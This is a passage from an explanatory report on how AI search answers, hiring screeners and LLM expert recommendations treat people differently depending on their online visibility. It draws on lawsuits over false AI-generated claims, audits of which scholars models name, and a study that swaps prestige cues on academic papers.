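Some customers acted on the summary, including one who canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told him that the claims were false. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* puts the documented cancellations at $388,000, while the company estimates its total damages at $110 million or more. Reddit users repeated the false claims, and their posts could be mistaken for independent confirmation in a later search. Some customers also followed the AI's suggestion to file complaints with the attorney general. Google said that it "acted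 quickly to fix it", but PPC Land reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim.

No court has ruled yet on whether Google was at fault in this case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), and no later ruling appears to be public. A German court has already held Google responsible for a similar mix-up. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes an AI Overview that called a publishing house "known for dubious business practices" after confusing it with companies suspected of fraud. Foo reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) that Google will appeal.

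Both plaintiffs are businesses, and Wolf River was the largest solar contractor in its state. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three, is much more like the plumber. *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy organization noyb filed for him, calls him a "regular person" with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story had his home town and the number and sex of his children right, but the rest was invented.

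Web search seems to have helped Holmen. ChatGPT wrote the story before it could look people up online, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the murder claim stopped after search was added. For a person with little information online, an agent that searches may therefore be safer than a model that answers from memory, provided that the agent does not rely on pages about somebody else. Nobody is known to have acted on the story about Holmen, and the complaint concerns the accuracy of personal data under EU law, not damages. In late November 2026, noyb's case log still listed the complaint as pending before Ireland's regulator.

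Well-known people can face such errors too. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A judge let part of his suit proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), and in October he alleged that the false statements had continued. A man known for his work with the FBI probably appears on many pages about other people's crimes, which a model can mistakenly attribute to him. In July 2026, a judge declined to dismiss a separate suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

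We can't tell from these cases whether obscure people suffer more such errors than famous ones, because only people who learn of a false statement can sue over it. In the US, a private plaintiff generally has to prove only negligence, whereas a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But Wolf River found out because its customers told it why they were leaving, whereas a bank that turns down a plumber because of bad news about the fund manager may never tell the plumber why.

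## Searching job applicants' online presence and checking their references

Employers search for bad news about applicants much as banks do about customers, but they count far more things as bad news. In July 2026 Callum Borchers reported in The Wall Street Journal that companies were using AI to dig through candidates' online histories. India's Hindustan Times appears to have run the same article under the title *AI Knows What You Did Online. Now Your Employer Does, Too* (2026), with a warning that "trying to cover your tracks can backfire". Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026) recounts his findings in detail.

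Ferretly, a screening company whose reported clients include Deloitte and Ally Financial, uses AI to search an applicant's posts, photographs and memes for signs of harassment, violence, prejudice or drug use. Its competitor Fama says it has supplied more than 45 million reports to over 3,600 customers. Fama also monitors current employees. Employers once ordered such searches mainly for executives. According to a summary by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources (2026), Ferretly's chief executive told the Journal that some clients now want them for every hire who deals with customers. Pete Newsome, the president of 4 Corner Resources, adds that social media screening now comes up even for warehouse and call-center jobs, though that is one recruiter's impression.

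Employers have long looked up job applicants. A Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2018) cites a 2017 survey in which 70% of over 2,300 hiring managers and personnel executives said they checked candidates' social media. AI lets employers search more widely with less effort. A recruiter might skim two profiles, while software can read ten years of posts and link the applicant to accounts that don't carry their name.

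### More posts, more chances to find a fault

The more an applicant has posted online, the more likely a screening program is to flag something by mistake. Suppose a program wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, perhaps because it misreads a joke or treats a quotation as the applicant's own opinion. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the error rate and *n* is the number of posts. The chance is 5% for an applicant with 50 posts, 63% for one with 1,000 and 99% for one with 5,000. All three have behaved equally well, but an employer that rejects anyone with a flag will reject almost every heavy poster. This is the reverse of visibility bias, because a large footprint unfairly hurts the applicant.

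Dividing the flags by the number of posts would correct for volume, but it would also give a low score to someone who posts often and has made one credible threat of violence. Having a recruiter read each flagged post in context is safer, but it takes time that the software was supposed to save.

People who write a lot under their own names are also easier to identify when they write anonymously. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author each time she gave it an unpublished 150-word sample of her writing. It could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Screening companies can also connect accounts through reused usernames, and facial recognition can match the photo on an anonymous account to another picture of the same person.

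Ferretly generally alerts the employer once it is at least 70% confident that the material belongs to the applicant. Newsome infers that roughly three in ten flags could be about the wrong person. If the confidence figures are accurate, three in ten is the worst case, because 70% is the minimum. For example, if half the alerts were at 70% and half at 98%, 16% would be wrong. But there seem to be no public figures on how accurate Ferretly's confidence is, and some applicants will be misidentified more often than others. When an applicant has no social media accounts, every match is wrong, and he can lose a job over what someone with the same name posted.

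Even a profile that is correctly matched to an applicant may be weak evidence. In *Social Media for Selection?* (Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues, 2016), recruiters rated the Facebook profiles of college students who were applying for jobs, and supervisors later rated the students' performance in their new jobs. The correlations between the two sets of ratings ran from −0.13 to −0.04, so the recruiters' impressions did not predict good performance. The recruiters also tended to rate women and white applicants higher. A program that looks only for threats or harassment, rather than forming an overall impression, may do better, but that needs to be tested separately.

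Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* is more optimistic. It argues that algorithms with broader data could better assess whether a candidate fits a company's culture, "even if the links between candidate traits and job success remain unclear". That concession greatly weakens the argument, because until someone establishes those links, an employer can't know how much weight to give a candidate's digital footprint.

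The best-known field experiment on such searches, *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2020), predates AI screening. Acquisti and Fong sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 US employers. Only the candidates' social media profiles revealed their religion or sexual orientation, so an employer had to search to find out. The Muslim candidate received 13% fewer interview invitations than the Christian one. The gap was not statistically significant nationally, but it was in Republican areas. The gay and straight candidates did equally well. Acquisti and Fong varied what the profiles contained, not how much there was to find. No published experiment appears to have repeated their design with an AI system screening the applicants.

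### Applicants who are hard to find

Applicants worried about old posts might delete everything, but Vinda Souza of RefAssured, a company that verifies applicants, told the Journal that if someone clearly once had an online presence and suddenly has none, "that would invite inquiry". RefAssured is building software to flag applicants with little online presence. According to Cyprus Mail, such tools look for a presence that is unusually shallow or newly built, partly because fake applicants have become easier to create.

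Souza was talking about people who vanish, but 4 Corner Resources stretches her remark to cover people who were never online, claiming that a blank presence now counts against an applicant "all on its own". Some evidence supports this for human recruiters. CareerBuilder, the job site behind the 2017 survey, also reported that 57% of employers said they were less likely to interview a candidate they couldn't find online, though what they did may differ. No one seems to have measured the penalty for AI tools.

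A thin online footprint can justify a closer look at an applicant, depending on the job. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applicants are fake and 80% of the fakes have a thin footprint. The table uses invented figures to show what a flag for a thin footprint would then mean in two occupations.

| Applicants | Genuine applicants with a thin footprint | Genuine applicants flagged | Fake applicants flagged | Chance that a flagged applicant is fake |
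|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 software developers | 15% | 147 | 16 | 10% |
| 1,000 warehouse workers | 60% | 588 | 16 | 3% |

For a developer, the flag raises the chance of a fake from 2% to 10%. That justifies asking for identification but is a poor reason to reject someone, since nine in ten flagged developers are genuine. For a warehouse worker, the flag is almost no evidence of a fake, but a tool tuned on developers would still flag most of the warehouse applicants.

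An online history that suddenly disappears is probably stronger evidence of dishonesty than one that was always thin, because fewer honest people have the first kind. An honest applicant may still delete old posts to hide from a stalker, or after reading that employers now use AI to search them. As more applicants delete posts for the second reason, a deleted history will become weaker evidence.

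Cyprus Mail advises applicants to avoid both extremes and build "a credible professional presence". This may well be sensible for an individual, but it also means that applicants do best with a tidy, deliberately maintained online footprint of moderate size. A consultant can treat the upkeep as marketing, while a warehouse worker would do it only to pass the software screening.

### Scores built from public profiles

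Other hiring software searches for merit, so a large online footprint should help applicants. Eightfold AI, a California company, scores applicants from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, for employers that include Microsoft and PayPal. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), draws on Eightfold's documents to describe how the company calculates the score.

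First, a language model compares the meaning of the job description with that of the applicant's profile, so that a data scientist at an insurance firm can match an opening for a machine learning engineer at a payments company. Then the software calculates more specific measures, including how far the applicant's skills overlap with the required ones, how their job titles have progressed, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and people who have done well in the job. A final model uses these measures to predict success. Eightfold trained this model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

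An applicant's online visibility could affect their score in two ways. First, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold supplements résumés with public material such as blogs, publications and conference appearances, which a nurse whose only online presence is a staff page doesn't have. Second, if past recruiters preferred candidates they could look up, a model trained on their choices may favor the kinds of career that produce online material, even if it never searches the web. The complaint doesn't establish that either effect lowered anyone's score.

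Eightfold disputes the plaintiffs' account of where it gets its data. It says it does not scrape social media (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*) and that it works with data that candidates share or customers supply (National Law Review). The plaintiffs quote its marketing material, which lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Crunchbase among its public sources, and cite similar statements in its privacy policy. The two sides may partly disagree about whether a LinkedIn profile counts as social media. It may also matter whether Eightfold uses public profiles to learn about careers in general or to look up the applicant.

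### The same CV, different scores

The most useful independent test of hiring software from 2026 covered CVs, not web footprints. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, examined two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February for *Humanless Resources*. The researchers created ten identical job listings for a technologist and ten fictional candidates with identical CVs. Each candidate applied to one listing, and then all ten applied to the same listing. They repeated the procedure with a legal officer's job, and also submitted CVs that ChatGPT had written using the language of the job description.

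Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also scored the ChatGPT versions higher than the human-written ones, although the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of the candidate's employers and universities. In this test, CVs that matched the advertisement's wording scored higher than CVs with details an employer could check, but the ChatGPT versions differed in both respects, so the design doesn't separate the two effects. Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version, so its scores may have changed since.

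Another Manatal feature, "candidate enrichment", scrapes public social media to build up candidates' profiles. The invented candidates presumably had little online for it to find, and Privacy International did not test whether a richer profile would have raised their scores.

Because the scores are unstable, that test needs many scores in each group. Suppose repeated scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, and a researcher wants to detect a 5-point penalty for having little online presence. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × 10²/5² scores, or 64. A researcher who compared one visible applicant with one obscure one would mostly be measuring noise. Even without such a penalty, the noise is a problem for applicants, because people normally apply for a job only once.

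### Asking people who know the applicant

References could help applicants with little online presence, because a former ward manager knows how a nurse works regardless of what a Google search finds. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports a correlation of 0.26 between reference checks and job performance, compared with 0.51 for structured interviews. Later researchers have argued that many of the review's figures are too high. Still, 0.26 is much higher than the recruiters achieved using Facebook profiles.

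Automated reference checks replace the recruiter's phone call with an online questionnaire or, more recently, an AI caller. The evidence on them is thin, and no independent study appears to have tested whether AI callers get franker answers than recruiters do, or whether automated checks treat obscure applicants differently from visible ones. In principle, the checks don't need to search the web, because the applicant supplies the referees' names. Online visibility could still matter if the software searches the web to confirm that the referees are real. A cleaner whose last boss ran a four-person firm without a website might then fail the check because the software finds too little about the boss online.

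### What an applicant can see and dispute

In the United States, the main protection is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. The law covers more than credit. Its definition of a "consumer report" includes information on a person's character, general reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring. A company that sells reports on applicants' social media therefore has to follow much the same rules as one that checks criminal records.

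Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The agency must use reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", disclose its sources on request and investigate anything the applicant disputes. For jobs that pay less than $75,000, which include most warehouse jobs, it must generally leave out adverse information more than seven years old, such as an offensive post from 2014. Criminal convictions are exempt from this limit.

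These rights are most useful to an applicant whose report includes information about someone else with the same name, since he can see the mistake and have it corrected before he loses the job. They are less useful to an applicant with little online presence. She can dispute the report as incomplete, but a statement that a search found little about her would be true. The harm comes from the employer's conclusion, which the FCRA doesn't regulate.

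The law also has a gap for AI agents. It applies to reports from an outside agency, so an employer that does its own search normally doesn't have to notify the applicant under it. *Your digital footprint could make you unemployable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer asked Claude to search for her name and list any red flags from an employer's point of view. She reports that it "tore me to shreds". This is only an anecdote, but any hiring manager could type the same request, whereas such a search used to take an afternoon. It is unsettled whether the company that supplies the AI system might then count as a reporting agency.

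Kistler and Bhaumik's suit may resolve part of that question. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and she got no interview. She and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, and that Eightfold sold them without the notices, copies and chances to correct errors that the FCRA and a similar California law require. They do not accuse Eightfold of discrimination. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that the system labels people with terms such as "introvert" before a human reads their application.

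The legal question is whether Eightfold "assembles or evaluates" information about people for others, as a reporting agency does, or only supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. That makes the factual dispute over its data important. In 2024 the CFPB said in guidance that a company selling scores could qualify as a reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the report, including public ones. The plaintiffs rely on this guidance, which the CFPB withdrew in May 2025 along with its opinion on name-only matching. The court can still find the guidance's reasoning persuasive.

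Opinions differ on whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), passed in 1970, should govern AI hiring tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) argues that FCRA duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, because extending an old statute would make developers responsible for too much. The FCRA sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, so a company that willfully violated the rights of one million applicants would owe them at least $100 million, even if nobody could show that a score was wrong.

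Eightfold moved the case to federal court on March 2, 2026, according to AI CERTs. At the end of April it was still in the pleading stage, when the court considers whether the claims can go forward. On October 1, Mills (2026) still described the theory as untested in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, and no ruling on it appears to be public. The Supreme Court's earlier decision in the TransUnion case may help the plaintiffs, because it allowed damages only for people whose reports had reached other businesses, and Eightfold's scores go to employers by design.

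The EU's AI Act imposes duties that, unlike the FCRA's, do not depend on an outside company having compiled a report on the applicant. It classes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. It exempts some tools that do only minor preparatory work, but never those that profile individuals, so a system that scores applicants on what it finds about them online should fall under the rules. The system's developer must meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An employer that uses it must tell applicants so, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

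The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so employers may not have to comply until then. Data protection law already lets applicants in the EU ask an employer what personal data it holds on them and have errors corrected. Britain has similar rules, and its data protection regulator warns that intrusive checks with specialist software are unlikely to be lawful, particularly when they reach information that isn't public.

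## Asking a model to name an expert

Banks and employers start a background search with a name, but other users ask an AI system to suggest someone, such as a physicist who could review a grant proposal or an estate agent who could sell a flat. Anyone the model leaves out never gets a score. Most of the evidence on whom models name is about scholars, because researchers can check the answers against publication databases.

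### Which physicists the models name

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open-weight models to recommend physicists and compared the answers with the records of the American Physical Society (APS). Most of the names belonged to real scientists, but the models favored senior, highly cited and productive ones. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and found that the lists overrepresented White scholars and underrepresented Asian ones. The lists also reproduced the male majority in physics. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* cites this audit as a reason to doubt that models recommend papers purely for their content.

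In a sequel also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) extended the audit to 22 models and repeated each request over periods of up to a month. Some requests specified a career stage, a field or a decade. The table gives averages across the models.

| Request | Names that match a real APS author | Scientists who fit the request |
|---|---|---|
| Senior physicists | 90% | 80% |
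| Early-career physicists | 73% | 15% |
| Specialists in condensed matter and materials | 90% | 59% |
| Specialists in physics education | 82% | 48% |
| Physicists active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Physicists active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% |

A user who explicitly asks for early-career physicists therefore gets mostly people who are not. The audit counts physicists as early-career if they have published for ten years or less, and as senior after twenty. Its records end in 2020, so they miss anyone who started publishing later, and some of the apparent failures may be correct answers. The first column probably makes models look more accurate than they are, because if a model invents a physicist called David Miller and any APS author has that name, the audit counts him as real.

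The audit also compares each list with the whole population of APS authors. It sorts the authors into four groups by citations: the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. If *p* is a group's share of the list and *q* is its share of all authors, the list's parity is

parity = 1 − (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃| + |*p*₄ − *q*₄|) / 2

A list that mirrors the population has a parity of 1. If a list of ten physicists had nobody from the bottom half, two from the next 30%, four from the next 15% and four from the top 5%, its parity would be 1 − (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.35)/2, or 0.40. The 22 models averaged between 0.31 and 0.44, so their lists were about as unrepresentative as this one.

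The models may name established physicists because they recall them more reliably. In another part of the audit, Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked the models for "statistical twins" of a given person, meaning physicists with a similar record and research focus. When that person was a famous physicist, 81% to 87% of the names were real, compared with 62% to 69% when the person was a physicist picked at random.

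*Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested how well models recall researchers' co-authors across disciplines and world regions. It prompted DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8×7B to list the co-authors and checked the lists against bibliographic data. The models did better on highly cited researchers. This advantage was smaller in some disciplines, such as clinical medicine, and in some regions, including parts of Africa. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better results for obscure researchers there, because a model that does poorly on everyone also shows a small gap. Some answers contained only a suggestion to try Google Scholar. One listed five names "based on a hypothetical search", with a request that the user verify them.

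Users can ask for less prominent people. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked models for physicists with few citations, the lists became more diverse, but the models refused more often and a smaller share of the names were real.

### What web search changed

Web search could help obscure experts by finding people the model doesn't remember. It could also hurt them by leading the model to whoever has the most web pages. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with built-in web search on and off.

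Their main results contain no evidence that search reduced the skew toward senior, highly cited people. With search on, the people on a list tended to be slightly more alike on a measure that combines productivity, citations and career stage. The lists also became less diverse by gender and ethnicity, and parity fell for the top 100 physicists. These results don't establish that search made the skew worse either, because they don't measure citations or seniority separately, and the people on a list can become more alike without becoming more eminent.

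Search did little to improve accuracy. About 90% of the names were real without it, and that share stayed level or rose slightly with search. Both models also returned fewer usable lists on most requests when searching, so the abstract's claim that search "primarily improves technical quality" is too generous. One improvement was that Gemini 2.5 Pro more often refused impossible requests, such as requests for physicists with a similar record to a politician's.

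Espín-Noboa and Méndez acknowledge that a test with web search "effectively audits the online presence" of scholars. They cite research finding that online visibility is an unreliable guide to scholarly prominence and tends to favor people who are senior or work in developed countries. That may explain why search narrowed the lists. The tests ran in October 2025, and an agent that plans dozens of searches might find people these models missed. No published audit of scholars seems to have tested such an agent.

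### Who asks, and for how many names

The third audit in the series, by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), covered 43 models and six disciplines, from biology to sociology. Each prompt described the user as either a recruiter or a PhD student looking for an adviser, and placed the user in one of five countries. The prompts were written in English, Spanish or German and asked for one, five or ten professors, junior or senior. The researchers sent 928,800 queries and compared the answers with records of 6.7 million scholars.

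Requests for senior professors returned mostly senior people, but requests for junior professors did not return junior ones. This supports the result for physics, and here the researchers counted careers up to 2025. However, they classed careers of between ten and twenty years as neither junior nor senior, so a junior professor who published her first paper as a student twelve years ago would count as a mistake.

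The user's role and the language of the prompt barely affected whom the models named. The user's country mattered more. Prompts that placed the user in Japan returned the most cited scholars and the lists least varied by ethnicity and country. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that databases may have merged different people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. If so, some of these highly cited scholars could be several less-cited researchers counted as one person.

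The audit measures prominence as the share of people on a list who are in the top third of their field by publications or citations. The choice of model explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in this share, so switching models is unlikely to give a user much more obscure names.

Lists of ten names matched the wider population more closely than single names did, but mainly because one person can't reflect the makeup of a whole field. The closer match is therefore weak evidence that longer lists reach less famous people. The share of people who worked in the requested field was also about 42 percentage points lower for lists of ten than for single names.

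### How the comparison group changes the verdict

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. The models preferred recent papers, and in natural language processing they also preferred papers by larger teams. But Tian and colleagues found no evidence that the models named too many scholars who were male, White or from developed countries.

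The studies differ in field, in the models they test, and in what they compare the models' lists with. The physics audits use every author in the APS records. Tian and colleagues used 50 "actual important scholars" per field, chosen by citation count and manual screening. To see how much this matters, suppose a model names 50 researchers, 42 of whom (84%) work in North America or Europe.

| Comparison group (invented figures) | Share in North America or Europe | Verdict on the model's list |
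|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field | 45% | 39 points too high |
| The 50 most cited researchers | 84% | No skew |
| The 50 who would give the best advice | 60% | 24 points too high |

The first two groups are the wrong standard for detecting visibility bias. Everyone in the field includes students who published one paper and left, and a user who asks for leading experts doesn't want a random sample of authors. The most cited researchers are a more sensible answer, but if researchers are cited partly because they are famous, as Merton argued, a list of them already contains the bias that the test is meant to detect. Detecting visibility bias requires the third group, but nobody has a reliable list of its members. Computer Weekly reports that the physics audits couldn't test a scientist's absolute influence because no "ground truth" for it exists.

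The paper by Tian and colleagues seems to contradict itself on citations, perhaps because it uses more than one comparison. Its abstract says that the models tend to recommend papers with more citations, but its results say that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the important ones. The study also classed any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which excludes obscure work. Only 15% of GPT-4o's recommendations counted as correct, along with 20% of Claude's and 3% of GLM's. The recommendations could therefore resemble the benchmark overall while mostly failing to match specific papers in it.

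The requests for early-career physicists avoid much of this problem because they specify a career stage. Someone with a thirty-year career is a wrong answer to such a request, whatever the right mix of people for a list of top physicists. The 15% figure is therefore stronger evidence of a preference for established people than any of the parity scores, even allowing for the gaps in the records. It doesn't show that the newcomers the models left out were as good as the people they named.

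### Estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is. The questions covered estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. Each model answered each question five times on July 24, 2026, which gave 2,400 answers.

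The models named an individual in 25.8% of answers. The true rate is probably higher, because the program used to detect names found only 62% of a set of known mentions. The rate was 35% for estate agents and 33% for car sellers, but only 9% for insurance brokers. Among the models, Grok 4.5 named someone in 38% of its answers, Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 22% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9%.

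Answers that named a person cited about as many web pages on average as answers that didn't (7.9 versus 8.8), but the types of pages differed.

| Type of page | Share of citations when the answer names a person | Share when it names nobody |
|---|---|---|
| A professional's own website | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Portals for the trade, such as property sites | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| Firms' websites | 44.1% | 45.5% |

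Answers that named someone also cited social networks less. This doesn't show that an estate agent should set up her own website, because the causation could run the other way. A model may link to her site because it is already recommending her. The finding on volume counts only the pages that an answer cites, not all the pages that exist about the person, so it doesn't show whether a large online presence helps.

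Żatuchin did not measure how good any of the professionals were. The results would look the same whether the models always named the best agent in Tallinn or the worst. The study shows how often models name an individual, but can't show whether they favor visible people beyond their merits.

Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the subject through Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of AI visibility and paid for the study. In its favor, the study publishes its coded data and withdraws a finding that would have helped sales. An early analysis had suggested that professionals become visible to AI through their employers' websites, but only because the program that sorted the citations mislabeled any site it didn't recognize, including Reddit, as an employer's page.

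The study had the comparison problem too. Żatuchin checked the answers against a list of 939 professionals he had compiled from LinkedIn. The models named only 26 of them, and none of the 255 on the Polish part of the list. A company that relied on the list would have told its Polish customers that AI never names individuals in their country, when 31% of the answers about Poland did. Among the 26, the top three received 45% of the mentions. That suggests naming is highly concentrated, but people on the list accounted for only about 7% of the mentions of individuals that the program found, so the pattern may not hold for people who weren't on the list.

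Some answers were about the wrong city. Car dealerships in Warsaw, Indiana, turned up in answers about Poland, and about one in ten of the pages cited for Polish car dealers belonged to local American businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol often replied with a question about which city the user meant, as in 66 of its 105 answers about Ireland, while the other models answered directly. The models confuse places with the same name, as a bank's software can confuse two people called David Miller. A car dealer in Warsaw, Poland, can therefore lose a recommendation to an American dealer that local customers could not use.

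### The language of the question

The study also tested whether the language of a question affects how often the models name an individual. It compared nine English questions about Vilnius and Tallinn with their exact translations into Lithuanian or Estonian. The models named an individual in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% of answers to the translations. A lack of local sources doesn't seem to explain the gap, because across all the Baltic questions, answers in the local languages cited more pages on average than answers in English (12.3 against 7.6).

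The gap is large but uncertain. The 360 answers came from only 18 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar, so together they carry about as much information as 55 independent answers. With a correction for this, the *p*-value is 0.074, meaning that if language made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

The wider results are also mixed. In Amsterdam, the models named someone in 19.0% of answers in English and 1.7% in Dutch. In Warsaw, they named someone in 29.0% of answers in English and 36.7% in Polish, though that difference could easily be chance. Some of the questions compared were not exact translations, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

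For scholars, the language of the prompt had almost no effect, but the two studies measured different things. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues told the models to return names and measured who was on the list. Żatuchin measured whether the models named anyone at all, using questions that let them recommend a firm instead. The models in Żatuchin's study also searched the web, where the language of a question can change which pages come up. An Estonian estate agent may therefore be more likely to be recommended when a foreign buyer asks in English than when a neighbor asks in Estonian, but nine questions are too few to be sure.

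## Paper recommendation and peer review with the content held fixed

The audits of named scholars can't show whether models favor famous people beyond their merits, because nobody knows how good the scholars omitted by the models were. With academic papers, researchers can keep the content fixed and swap only the prestige cues, so any change in the verdict must come from those cues or from chance. The results concern papers, so they are only indirect evidence about how an agent would judge an accountant or a nurse.

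### Ten papers with swapped records

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, by Jinadu and colleagues, is a full swap test. The researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science, such as how to analyze product reviews that contain conflicting opinions. They paired each question with ten real papers and asked a model to recommend one. For each paper, the model saw the title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with the authors' affiliations and h-indexes. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

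Eight models answered every question under three conditions. In the first, the papers had their true records. In the second, prestigious and obscure papers swapped records. For example, a leading-conference paper with 767 citations swapped records with one that had 60. In the third, mid-ranking papers received inflated records. For one paper, the highest h-index among its authors rose from 4 to 77. The titles and abstracts stayed the same in all three.

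The swap changed the models' picks in 39.2% of cases, and inflation changed them in 21.7%.

| Model | Picks changed by the swap | Picks changed by inflation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.2% | 35.2% |

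The last five are small open-weight models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers tested separately, changed 37.6% of its picks after the swap, a rate among those of the small models and well above GPT-5.4's. The rate also varied by topic, from 15.7% for questions about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarization.

To find out which parts of the record matter, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three of the small models. They showed each model ten copies of one paper, with the same title and abstract but different records, and noted which copy it chose. Venue had the most influence, with a weight of 0.35 out of a total of 1, followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citations (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). These weights are shares of a small effect, because the five cues together predicted the choices poorly (a fit of 0.033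 on a scale from 0 to 1). Most choices between identical papers must therefore have depended on something else, such as position in the list or chance.

Venue also counted for more than affiliation when models judged people. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score applicants from 0 to 10. Having published in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, added 1.94 points, while a link to MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil added 0.34. A *Nature* paper is an achievement, so the higher score may be fair for a research job, but it is harder to defend for business loans, which were among the applications tested. By contrast, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached citations to true and false claims and found that the prestige of the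 cited venue made almost no difference to seven models' error rates.

### How much of the change is chance

A model can change its pick when given an identical prompt again, because under default settings models normally choose their words partly at random. Jinadu and colleagues used those settings and do not report how often repeating a prompt changed the pick, so we can't attribute all of the 39.2% to prestige.

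In the same study, inflation changed 21.7% of picks, including any chance changes, so chance alone probably accounts for no more than about 22 of the 39.2 points. How often the models picked each kind of paper overall also changed after the swap. Chance shouldn't cause that, because random changes in one direction should offset those in the other.

| Paper's true standing | Share of picks, true records | After the swap | After inflation |
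|---|---|---|---|
| Top (30% of candidates) | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Middle (30% of candidates) | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| Low (20% of candidates) | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% |
| New, from 2024–2026 (20% of candidates) | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

Prestige clearly influenced the recommendations. Top papers lost 19.6 points, so the records must have changed at least about 20% of the picks, and could have changed up to about 39%.

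The swap removed most of the top papers' advantage without giving it to the low-ranking ones. One explanation is that the models also responded to the content, which still favored the top papers. Another is that they recognized famous titles regardless of the records shown beside them. Some top papers may also have kept their own records, since each set contained three top papers and only two low-ranking ones.

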